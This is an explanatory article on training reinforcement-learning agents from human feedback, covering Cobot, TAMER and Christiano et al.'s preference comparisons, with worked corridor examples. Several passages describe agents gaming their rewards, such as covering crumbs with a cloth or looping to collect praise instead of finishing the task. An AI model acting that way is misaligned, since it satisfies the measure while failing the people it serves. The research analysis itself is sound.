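# Learning reward functions from human preferences in reinforcement learning, from Cobot to Christiano et al.

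## The basic ideas of training an agent from human judgements

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A programmer normally defines that reward, either by writing a formula or by using a number the task already produces, such as a video game score. For many tasks, nobody has a suitable formula or number. In those cases, people can watch what the agent does and judge it, and the agent learns from their judgements.

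Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described the best-known method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips of the agent's behaviour looked better. By then, researchers had been training agents from people's reactions for well over a decade, but they had not agreed on how an agent should interpret them.

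Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that engineers now fine-tune chat language models with reward models, which are estimates of a reward function fitted to human feedback. Alongside these, they use rewards that a program can check by itself, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Lambert adds that the makers of Midjourney and other image generators fine-tune their systems on users' choices among several pictures.

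### Easy to recognise, hard to score

Suppose a programmer wants Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg, to do a backflip. Anyone can tell a backflip from a fall, but a reward for one is harder to write because the programmer has to build it from the robot's sensor readings and motor commands. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post on the 2017 paper, gives the formula its team wrote: a measure of backward roll multiplied by the sum of one, 0.3 times the robot's height, 0.1 times a term for the work its joints do, and 0.05 times its backward slide. Knowing what a backflip is doesn't tell a programmer to choose 0.3 or 0.05. The formula took two hours to write and it worked, but the team found the result much less elegant than the backflip of a robot that learned from about 900 human judgements. This is only one task, and the people judging the elegance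 had built the method that learns from human judgements, so the example shows only that a hand-written reward can be slow to get right.

The worse outcome is a reward formula that the agent can satisfy without doing the task. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A robot rewarded for leaving no visible crumbs on the table could earn the reward by throwing a cloth over them.

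An alternative is to show the agent what to do. Given recordings of someone performing the task, the agent can copy the recorded action in each situation, which is the simplest form of imitation learning. It can also estimate a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour and then train on that estimate, which is inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods need someone who can perform the task, and few people could make Hopper flip by steering its joints. Christiano and colleagues say that demonstrations do not help with robots that have many joints and non-human bodies. In their survey of the field, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) add that some tasks are too hard for people to do well, and that copying may require many good recordings, which cost money and contain mistakes.

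Judging takes less skill than performing. The survey cites a 2018 experiment by Warnell and colleagues in which people trained an agent by giving feedback, then did the task themselves. The agent did better than its trainers. Lambert makes a similar point about language models, where telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But OpenAI warns that people who don't understand the task well may give less helpful feedback.

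It is impractical for a person to grade everything the agent does, because deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) needs so much experience. Each Atari run in Christiano et al. lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Watching one run at normal speed would take 116 eight-hour days, while the computer finished it in about one day. Grading would take even longer. The paper's contractors took three to five seconds over an average judgement, and at three seconds each, 50 million grades would take about twenty years of full-time work. The agent therefore has to learn from a few hours of human judgements that cover only a small part of its experience.

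### The vocabulary, on a corridor

In a simple example, an agent has to leave a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 1, and the exit is in cell 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. The episode ends when it reaches the exit. The agent loses one point per step, so the fastest route gets the highest total. Sutton and Barto use the same scoring in *Reinforcement Learning* for a car that has to climb out of a valley.

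The *state* is the part of the agent's situation that matters for its next decision, which here is the cell number. The *actions* are left and right. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Two example policies for the corridor are always stepping right and tossing a fair coin at every step to choose the direction. The *reward function* gives a number to each pair of state and action, here always −1.

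The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards often count for less, by a *discount* factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

An agent that always steps right reaches the exit in four steps, for a return of −4 if γ is 1 and −3.44 if γ is 0.9. Christiano and colleagues set γ to 0.99 on Atari, so a reward about 69 steps away, or just under five seconds of play, counts half as much as an immediate one.

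Three more quantities measure how good a situation or an action is, and all three depend on the policy.

- The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows π from there on.
- The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return that it can expect if it takes action *a* now, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards.
- The *advantage* is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$: how much better the action is in that state than what the policy does there on average.

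These are the figures for the corridor when γ is 1. The bottom two rows show the *state distribution*, which is how often each situation occurs under a given policy.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, always right | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Value, coin toss | −20 | −18 | −14 | −8 |
| Share of steps, always right | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of steps, coin toss | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

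The advantage of stepping right in cell 3 depends on the policy. The action value is −1 for the step plus the value of cell 4, where the agent lands. Under the coin-toss policy, this is −1 − 8 = −9, and the value of cell 3 is −14, so the advantage is +5. Under the always-right policy, it is −1 − 1 = −2, which equals the value of cell 3, so the advantage is 0. Stepping left has an advantage of −5 under the first policy and −2 under the second. The corridor and its reward are the same in both cases, so stepping right loses its advantage only because the agent already does it every time.

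The state distribution matters when people judge samples of behaviour. Someone who watches ten randomly chosen steps of the coin-toss agent will see cell 4 about once. A reward estimate based on those steps therefore has the least evidence near the exit, even though an agent that has learned to walk straight to the exit spends a quarter of its steps in cell 4.

### What a system can do with a person's reaction

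Suppose the agent no longer receives the −1, and a person standing by the corridor presses a button instead. The simplest signal they can give is *scalar feedback*, a positive or negative number for what the agent has just done. Say they press +1 whenever it steps right and do nothing when it steps left.

One option is to use the number directly as the reward, so that the agent learns to collect as many presses as it can. This works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but the person has to keep reacting for as long as the agent is to keep learning. It also treats each press as reward to be accumulated, when the person meant it as a sign that the agent was going the right way. With γ at 0.9, an agent in cell 3 that walks out collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. An agent that steps right, steps back and repeats this forever collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² and so on, which adds up to about 5.3. Unless the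 person starts to punish the steps back, an agent that maximises its reward will therefore never leave the corridor.

Engineers can instead fit a model of the person's feedback and have the agent act on its predictions. They record the person's judgements and adjust a function of state and action until its predictions match them, which is ordinary supervised learning. The agent can then choose the action with the highest predicted feedback, or treat the predictions as rewards and maximise their sum over time. Either way, the person no longer has to be present at every step. In the Atari runs with human feedback, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which cover at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run, while the model supplied rewards for the whole run. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, puts the person's share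 lower, at around 0.1%, and describes the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour. The drawback is that designers can't be certain the model's predictions are right in situations that nobody has judged.

It is also possible to change the policy directly, with no reward in between. Zhang and colleagues describe a system called Advise, which Griffith and colleagues published in 2013. It treats each reaction as a verdict of "right" or "wrong" on the action and assumes that the person gives the correct verdict with some probability *C*. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" verdicts in a state, the agent takes it with probability

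$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

Suppose *C* is 0.8. After one "right" for stepping right in cell 3, the agent takes that step with probability 0.8. After a second "right", the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The agent does not shuffle back and forth, because it does not add up rewards. It also does not look ahead, so the person has to know which action is best in the long run and give feedback accordingly.

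### Scores and comparisons

With scalar feedback, people have to score behaviour on a consistent scale. A trainer who gives +1 for a feeble hop in the first minute has to decide what score a half-decent flip deserves in the fortieth. The other common form of feedback, the *comparison*, avoids this problem. A person sees two clips, which are short stretches of behaviour, and picks the better one. In the corridor, one clip might show the agent going from cell 2 to 3 to 4 and the other from cell 2 to 1 and back to 2. The person picks the first without having to score either.

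Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could much more easily give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues see a further benefit in judging stretches of behaviour rather than single movements. It is hard to tell whether one movement of a many-jointed robot was good, but people can see the outcome of a whole sequence.

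However, a comparison carries very little information, which OpenAI counts as a single bit. The person's choice in the corridor does not show how much better the first clip was, which of its two steps made the person prefer it, or whether the clip was good at all. Lambert notes that when people compare two answers from a language model, both may be wrong, and the preferred answer is then just the less bad one. The model can still learn from such a choice, but only about the difference between the two.

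The same form of feedback can be used in different ways. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list earlier work that learned policies directly from preferences, as well as work that fitted a reward function to them. In either case, the designer has to decide what the person meant by the feedback, and a wrong guess can prevent the agent from learning a good policy. They also report simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues in which an algorithm's convergence on a good policy depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind it assumed.

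Researchers have interpreted human feedback in four main ways. Isbell and colleagues, who built the chat-room agent Cobot (2001), treated it as a reward to maximise. Knox and Stone, in TAMER (2008–2009), treated it as a label on the action that the person had just seen. MacGlashan and colleagues, in COACH (January 2017), treated it as a comment on the agent's current policy, much like the advantage function. Christiano and colleagues (June 2017) treated comparisons as evidence of a reward that the person has in mind but never states.

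## Cobot and feedback treated as a reward to maximise

The simplest way to use people's reactions is to treat them as the reward itself. This makes most sense when the agent's whole job is to please people. For example, if a chat-room agent tells jokes and suggests topics, its remarks are good if the people in the room enjoy them. A cleaning robot, however, can win its owner's approval and still fail at its job by leaving the table dirty.

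Cobot was an agent of this kind. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) described its training in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which won the best paper award at the 2001 conference on Autonomous Agents. They expected that hand-written rules for when a remark is welcome would be inaccurate and would become outdated as tastes changed. Reinforcement learning can instead use a numerical reward after each action. Its algorithms also assign credit for a reward to earlier actions, so users can in principle react to how a conversation turned out without working out which remark was responsible. As long as users keep reacting, the agent can adapt to their changing tastes.

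### LambdaMOO and the nine actions

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at the research laboratory Xerox PARC in 1990. It had 4,836 active accounts in 2000. It is laid out as a mansion, and every room has its own chat channel. Besides speaking, users can type verbs such as "comfort" or "hug", and everyone in the room sees a line of text describing the gesture. Users can also program their own verbs.

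Cobot connected to LambdaMOO as a human user would and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people. From September 1999 it only responded to others. It recorded who interacted with whom, answered questions about these statistics and made crude conversation. In May 2000 the team let it act unprompted as well, with nine actions to choose from:

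- stay silent;
- announce that it wants to discuss sports, or that it wants to discuss politics (two actions);
- quote a sentence from the sports section or the politics section of the *Boston Globe* (two actions);
- start a "roll call" from a noun, or from a verb phrase, that someone has just used (two actions);
- comment on the state of the room, for example "It sure is quiet";
- introduce two users whom it has not seen interact.

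A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game. Someone who is sick of a topic announces, say, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who feels the same way joins in.

During the five-month experiment, Cobot chose one of these actions about every three and a half minutes. The team kept the pace slow because users had little patience with programs that filled the room with text.

### From a hug to a change in the policy

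The team gave Cobot two new verbs, *reward* and *punish*, which any user could invoke at any time to send it a positive or negative number. Cobot also took some of LambdaMOO's ordinary verbs as feedback, such as *hug* for approval and *spank* for disapproval, but gave them less weight. Users had been responding to Cobot's replies with *hug* and *spank* long before it could learn from feedback.

Cobot credited any feedback to its most recent unprompted action until it took another. If it quoted a line about baseball, and two minutes later a user asked it for statistics, liked the answer and hugged it, the hug counted in favour of quoting the sports section. Isbell and colleagues accepted such errors as noise. Cobot never announced which of its remarks it was learning from, and only some users could tell.

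Cobot learned with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions to raise the expected reward. It stored a weight for each pair of action and situation feature. The features included how active a user was, how many of that user's usual companions were present and whether anyone had made a roll call recently. One feature was always on, so its weights recorded what the user liked regardless of the situation. All the weights started at zero, so the nine actions were equally likely at first.

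### Users who want different things

Isbell and colleagues ran a separate learner for each user, with its own state features and policy, rather than pooling everyone's feedback. Cobot chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of the users in the room.

Cobot used a separate learner for each user for several reasons. People in LambdaMOO differed so much that Cobot had to take into account who was present, and a single learner would have had to learn how much that mattered. It would also have had to track which of roughly 250 users were present, and each extra user doubles the number of possible combinations. Cobot received fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month, yet it had to learn fast, because users who saw no effect would stop training it. The team also expected a few enthusiasts to give far more feedback than everyone else, and did not want them to decide how Cobot treated the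 whole room.

Pooling would also have meant assuming that +1 from one person is worth the same as +1 from another. For the method of combining users, the team refers to a paper by one of its members, Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton imagines a home entertainment system that picks television programmes, with a dial for each resident to reward it. A resident who turns the dial twice as far as the others should not get twice the control. Shelton therefore compares rewards only within one person's feedback, and gives each person present an equal vote on the policy:

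$$\pi(x,a) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)\, v_s(x,a)}{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)}$$

Here *x* is what the agent observes, and $v_s(x,a)$ is the share of person *s*'s vote that goes to action *a* in that situation. The term $\alpha_s(x)$ is the part of a fixed budget that *s* allocates to the situation. Everyone has the same budget, but each person can put most of theirs into the situations that matter most to them.

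A person's best vote depends on how others vote, so it can differ from the policy they prefer. Suppose Ann wants only the first of two actions, while Ben wants an even mix of both. When Ann votes entirely for the first action, Ben gets an even mix only if he votes entirely for the second. If Ann then leaves the room and Ben's vote stays the same, the agent will take the second action every time, which Ben doesn't want. Shelton's algorithm avoids this by storing each person's preferred policy separately from their vote. It estimates that policy from how the person's average reward varied as the agent tried different policies. Whenever someone arrives or leaves, it recomputes the votes by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody would do better by changing only their own.

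In one of Shelton's simulations, an agent can go round either of two loops that meet at a single junction. One person rewards the left loop and another rewards the right. An agent that maximises the sum of the two rewards can stay on the left loop forever, so the second person may get nothing. An agent that averages the two preferred policies dithers around the junction. With Shelton's votes, the agent picks a loop at random each time it reaches the junction and then goes straight round. Shelton tested the method only on small simulated problems like this one, where the people's rewards followed fixed rules. Even so, the example shows that when feedback from more than one person is used as the reward, the designer still has to decide how one person's numbers compare with another's.

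### What five months of training produced

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, of which 3,171 drew reward or punishment from users. About 95% drew no feedback. The feedback was also spread very unevenly across the 254 users who gave it. Of these, 218 gave feedback on 20 actions or fewer, and 15 gave it on 50 or more. One person, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, supplied nearly a fifth of the total.

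For most users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to uniform, so it chose among the nine actions almost at random. The team did not find this surprising, since most people had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference and may not have had one. The results were clearer for User M and another dedicated trainer, User S.

| | User M | User S |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and punishment events | 594 | 69 |
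| Favoured behaviour | Roll calls | Social commentary |
| Probability under the learned policy | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Probability under uniform choice | 0.22 (two actions) | 0.11 (one action) |

User M's policy was even narrower than the table suggests. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was 0.03, compared with 2.2 for a uniform choice among nine actions. An even split between the two kinds of roll call would have given about 0.69, so the policy must have chosen the same kind nearly every time.

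The team then compared each user's average reward for the nine actions with the policy Cobot had learned for that user. For both users, the two rankings agreed closely. When either user was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards the actions that user preferred, and it became more uniform again when the user left.

For a few other users, the policy also depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than in the Living Room. The team inferred these patterns from the learned weights and watching the users, but did not test them, for example by staging a series of roll calls.

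These results show that ordinary rewards and punishments from people with no training in the task could produce a policy that matched what those people had rewarded. They are much weaker evidence that people liked the result, because the team checked the policies against the same feedback that had trained them and had no comparison group, such as one with a Cobot that chose at random. The team also considered it virtually impossible to repeat the experiment, because LambdaMOO was a live community spread around the world.

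### Why reward fell while Cobot learned

Cobot's average reward fell, whereas in most reinforcement learning experiments a rising average reward is the standard sign of success. The average reward also fell for Users M and S, even as Cobot's policies came to match their preferences.

Isbell and colleagues added up rewards and punishments, ignoring their signs, and found that this total fell too. Users were therefore giving less of both, rather than switching from praise to punishment.

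The team offers two explanations. The first is that users' tastes change. LambdaMOO users highly prized novelty, and a feature that delighted them in its first week could irritate them later. The team bases this on its own experience of LambdaMOO and admits that the effect is hard to quantify. The second is that users stopped responding once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. The team regards Users M and S as strong evidence for this, because their feedback became rarer as Cobot learned what they liked.

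That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who had grown tired of training Cobot would have produced the same record. Users could also stop giving feedback because Cobot annoyed them. *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, a later journal article by Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), reports that some users complained about the extra text in the Living Room. The team added a *silence* verb that stopped Cobot from speaking aloud for a random length of time, and LambdaMOO already let users "gag" an object to hide everything it produced. Someone who had gagged Cobot would give it no more feedback, just like someone who was happy with it.

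A learner that treats feedback as reward cannot distinguish these silences. In the team's framework, the agent receives a reward at every step, which may be zero. Shelton's method explicitly gives a zero to everyone who is absent. Cobot therefore probably also scored silence as zero for people who were present.

The harm done by those zeros depends on the algorithm. Suppose a simple learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new reward. A user praises roll calls with +1 until the estimate is close to 1, and then enjoys them without comment, so each one earns 0. After 22 more roll calls, the estimate has fallen to about 0.9²², or 0.1, which is the same as for an action that started at zero and has earned a single +1. The user still likes roll calls, but will have to praise them again to raise the estimate.

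Policy gradient methods can be more robust to silence. In the most basic version, each update is proportional to the reward, so a reward of zero changes nothing. But many versions first subtract the average reward so far, and a zero that is worse than usual then makes the action less likely. Cobot's policy for User M still gave roll calls a probability of 0.99, so the silence had evidently not erased that preference.

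The team concluded that average reward was an inadequate measure of Cobot's success, and perhaps the wrong one. The algorithm was designed to maximise average reward, so this conclusion also undermines the case for using feedback as the reward. If users stop rewarding an agent once they are happy with it, its reward falls because it has succeeded. MacGlashan and colleagues later took the different view that people praise an action for being better than the agent's usual behaviour, so praise fades as the agent improves.

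### Rewards for what the agent should do next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that feedback can rise during training, although they had expected it to fall, partly because of Cobot. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen, to bake a cake. Participants dragged the mouse to send any reward between −1 and +1, and the robot learned with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Over the first three quarters of training, participants gave more and more rewards per action, and by the third quarter many were giving about one for every action.

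Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people rewarded the robot more once they realised that their feedback was working. But their experiment was very different from LambdaMOO, where Cobot's users were volunteers who could leave at any time over five months. The robot's trainers had one clear goal and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well it baked. The reported trend also stops before the last quarter of the training, so it doesn't show whether people stopped giving feedback once the robot had nearly learned to bake the cake.

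In the kitchen, participants could attach a reward to a particular object by clicking on it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many people used them to tell the robot what to do next, which is another problem with taking feedback at face value. When the robot was facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or an empty baking tray that was still there. No correct step in the recipe ends in that position, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that the reward could only mean "use this".

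The algorithm ignored which object people had clicked and treated every reward as feedback on what the robot had already done. If the robot had just put down the eggs when a participant rewarded the bowl, the reward strengthened putting down the eggs. Assuming that feedback concerns the latest action mostly risked crediting the wrong past remark in Cobot's case, but here people were rewarding actions the robot hadn't taken yet.

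Participants also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average. Most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues thought participants might be trying to encourage the robot, or might have given up on negative rewards because it did not visibly react to them. Generous praise can keep an agent going in circles, as it did in the corridor, a problem Knox and Stone took up in their work on TAMER. Still, 17 of the 18 participants taught the robot to bake. Q-learning could evidently cope with a good deal of misread feedback on a task of this size, which had about 10,000 states and at most seven actions in each.

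### Learning without a model of the feedback

Cobot came before the other systems in this line of work, but it had no reward model. Its learners used people's feedback to update policies and value estimates directly. Shelton's method comes closest to having a reward model, since it estimates how a person's average reward depends on the agent's policy. But that estimate is for the policy as a whole, and the algorithm uses it to set the votes, not to supply rewards for individual actions that nobody has judged.

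Cobot could therefore improve its policy for a user only when that user reacted to something. According to the 2006 article, it also learned without asking for reactions, by imitating other people. Cobot recorded how users responded to each other's gestures, and when someone hugged it, it could copy what others had done when that person hugged them. It kept separate records for each user, which mattered for verbs such as *zap*, a static shock that some users meant as a friendly greeting and others as a sign of extreme displeasure. But imitation only helped Cobot respond to people. It still depended on rewards to decide when to speak first and what to say, and users mostly gave none.

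## TAMER and feedback treated as a label on each action

Cobot could learn only when someone reacted to it. In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) described an agent that instead fits a model of its trainer's feedback and uses that model at every step, even after the trainer has left. The method also depends on interpreting feedback differently, as a label on each action.

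A program that learns checkers by reinforcement learning may get its only reward when the game ends, and then has to work out which moves deserved it. This is the credit assignment problem. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) argue in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that a human trainer removes most of this problem. A trainer who sees a careless move can punish it at once, before any piece is lost, because they know where it will lead. Their feedback already reflects the move's expected consequences, so it is closer to an action value than to a reward, and an agent that added up expected future feedback would count those consequences twice.

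If that is right, the agent doesn't need reinforcement learning. Each action is an example, the trainer's feedback is its label, and the agent can learn to predict the label by supervised learning. It then takes whichever action it expects the trainer to rate highest. In the corridor example, this means setting the discount factor γ to 0, which Knox and Stone call *myopic* learning.

### How the agent learns

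Let $H(s,a)$ be the feedback that the trainer would give for action *a* in state *s*, and $\hat{H}(s,a)$ the agent's estimate of it. At every time step, the agent does the following:

1. It reads the feedback *h* that has arrived since the last step.
2. If *h* is not zero, it compares *h* with its prediction for the action being judged and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If *h* is zero, it leaves the model alone.
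3. It predicts the feedback for each action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Knox and Stone used a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the state and action by a weight and adds up the results. With features *f*, weights *w* and step size α, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f.$$

Suppose the corridor agent has a separate weight for each pair of cell and action, all starting at 0, and α is 0.1. The trainer gives +1 for a step right in cell 3. The estimate for that step rises to 0.1, while the estimate for stepping left stays at 0, so the agent will step right the next time it is there. The estimate is still far from +1, but the agent only has to rank the actions as the trainer would.

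If the trainer now watches a hundred more visits to cell 3 without pressing anything, the estimate stays at 0.1. A learner that counted silence as a reward of zero would gradually have moved the estimate towards 0, as the roll-call example showed for Cobot. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, skip these updates because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have gone away satisfied. But in their 2012 experiment, in which people trained a simulated robot in a maze, the model updated at every step, with or without feedback. In the corridor, updating this way during silence would shrink the estimate for stepping right towards 0 without pushing it below the estimate for stepping left. This ordering is less secure when actions share features, because an update for one action also changes the predictions for others.

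The agent tries actions at random only to break ties, so it relies on the trainer to make it explore. The trainer punishes a bad action each time the agent repeats it, until the feedback the agent predicts for that action falls below what it predicts for another. This works only if the trainer recognises the action as bad. An agent praised for a passable action may never try a better one that its trainer hasn't thought of.

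The model also has to take both the state and the action as inputs. When Knox and colleagues modelled feedback as a function of the state alone, the agent learned almost nothing. They point out that the trainer would then have to rank all the states correctly, whereas a model of states and actions only needs to give the best action in each state the highest value.

In a supplement to the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explain how to convert an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm into TAMER with few changes to the code. They start with Sarsa, which learns action values from the rewards that follow each action. The programmer sets γ to 0, so the agent no longer considers anything beyond its next action. The programmer also replaces the task's reward with human feedback, makes the agent always choose the action with the highest prediction, and skips the update when there is no feedback. Knox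 and Stone also suggest a smaller step size.

### Which action the trainer meant

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, a game in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears a row by filling it. Their agent chose only where each piece should land, so it made less than one decision a second, and trainers had time to judge each placement.

Decisions come much faster in Mountain Car, where a simulated car in a valley must drive back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. In the 2009 experiment, the car chose whether to accelerate left, right or not at all about every 0.15 seconds. By the time a trainer had seen something they liked and pressed a key, the car had already taken other actions.

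Knox and Stone assume that each press is about one earlier action, and give every recent action credit equal to the probability that it was the one. If *f(x)* is the probability density of a delay of *x* seconds, an action that started $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

For Mountain Car, they took all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to be equally likely. The credit for a step is then the part of that 0.4-second window that it covers, divided by 0.4. If the press comes just as a step ends, the last four steps get these shares:

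| Step | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15–0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30–0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45–0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The model multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds up the results and treats the sum as a single example with the label *h*.

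This can still reward the wrong action. Suppose the car accelerated left in the two oldest steps and right in the two most recent, and the trainer gives +1 because they liked the switch. In a simple model with one weight for left and one for right, left gets 0.75 of the credit and right gets 0.25. With α at 0.1 and both weights at 0, the press raises the left weight by 0.075 and the right weight by 0.025. Knox and Stone accept that the method will sometimes apply feedback to actions the trainer didn't mean, but they expect little harm because the credit is spread over several recent steps. The trainer's other presses will also cover different mixtures of actions.

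The lower limit of 0.2 seconds comes from William Hockley's 1984 study of how quickly people respond in visual searches. Knox and colleagues proposed a more realistic curve, with a peak and a long tail for slow reactions, but both curves cover only actions that have already happened. They suspected that trainers also judge what they expect the agent to do next, like an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. Thomaz and colleagues had seen this in their kitchen task, where people rewarded a bowl that the robot had not yet picked up. TAMER had no way to use such feedback, so Knox and Stone told the Mountain Car trainers not to give feedback on future actions.

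### What trainers achieved in Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compare this with published results for agents that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
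|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods, which search directly for good policies, learned nothing in their first hundred games or more but eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play better.

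The trainers' limited knowledge may not be the only reason for this low limit on performance. Some of the stronger methods used the same kind of linear model, so such a model can represent excellent play. Knox and Stone suspect that the limit comes from their use of small, fixed-size updates, which had also failed when others tried them on Tetris with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also suggest that a linear model may be good enough to pick the best placement but not to predict a person's feedback.

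The speed is impressive, but the three games leave out the trainers' practice. Trainers had two practice runs first, and Knox and Stone reported the third. They also gave trainers advice on strategy, such as punishing more often until the agent did what they wanted and then rewarding it heavily. With only nine trainers, the averages are unstable. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which added about 90 lines to that game's average. In a later Tetris experiment, eight of the 27 trainers had agents that cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

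On Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three agents for 20 attempts per agent, using the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with two carefully tuned versions of Sarsa, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the version tuned for three attempts throughout. They also beat the version tuned for 20 for the first five attempts, after which the two were about equal. Results depended heavily on the trainer. Agents with the best five trainers did better than both versions of Sarsa, while those with the worst five ended up somewhat behind the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

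Before training an agent, people had written instructions to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that feedback can pass on what a trainer knows. It gives less evidence about whether people can train an agent on a task they couldn't do themselves, which is one of the main attractions of learning from judgements.

Later researchers extended TAMER in several ways, such as adapting it to agents that choose from a continuous range of actions. Another extension was Deep TAMER, the 2018 agent by Warnell and colleagues that outplayed its own trainers. It replaced the linear model with a deep neural network but still treated feedback as a label on recent behaviour.

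### Reward loops

TAMER's agent ignores the future, which seems strange when it has to reach a goal. Knox and Stone's best defence of this choice is that looking ahead can make the agent avoid the goal altogether.

The corridor agent had this problem when it earned +1 for every step towards the exit and 0 for every step back. With γ at 0.9, stepping forward and back forever is worth 5.26, while the three steps out from cell 2 are worth 2.71. With γ at 0, the agent compares only the +1 for stepping forward with the 0 for stepping back, so it steps forward three times and leaves.

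The trainer could give a bigger reward for leaving. In cell 4, right next to the exit, the agent chooses between that reward and stepping back to collect more praise. Shuttling back and forth from there is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is 1.4 when γ is 0.7, 4.7 when it is 0.9 and 49.7 when it is 0.99. The trainer would therefore have to press the reward button two, five or fifty times for the final step. When γ is 1, no number of presses is enough, because the agent can collect unlimited praise by never finishing. Punishing each step back with −1 would solve the problem, but only if trainers are willing to punish as much as they praise.

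People who train agents usually give more praise than punishment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than punishment, and one had given equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents played badly had given more praise.

In the same 2012 paper, they trained new agents on each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' finished reward models, using different values of γ. With γ at 1, the car failed to reach the goal before time ran out under all 19 models, and with γ at 0.99 it failed under 18. Yet for every model, the agent with γ at 1 collected more predicted praise per attempt than the agent with γ at 0. Maximising predicted praise therefore led the agents away from the task. However, the trainers had given their feedback to myopic agents,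 and they might have given different feedback to agents that looked ahead.

Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which paid volunteers on the web trained such agents live. The volunteers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Knox and Stone kept data from 42 trainers, each of whom had an agent with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), even with only ten trainers in one group and seven in the other.

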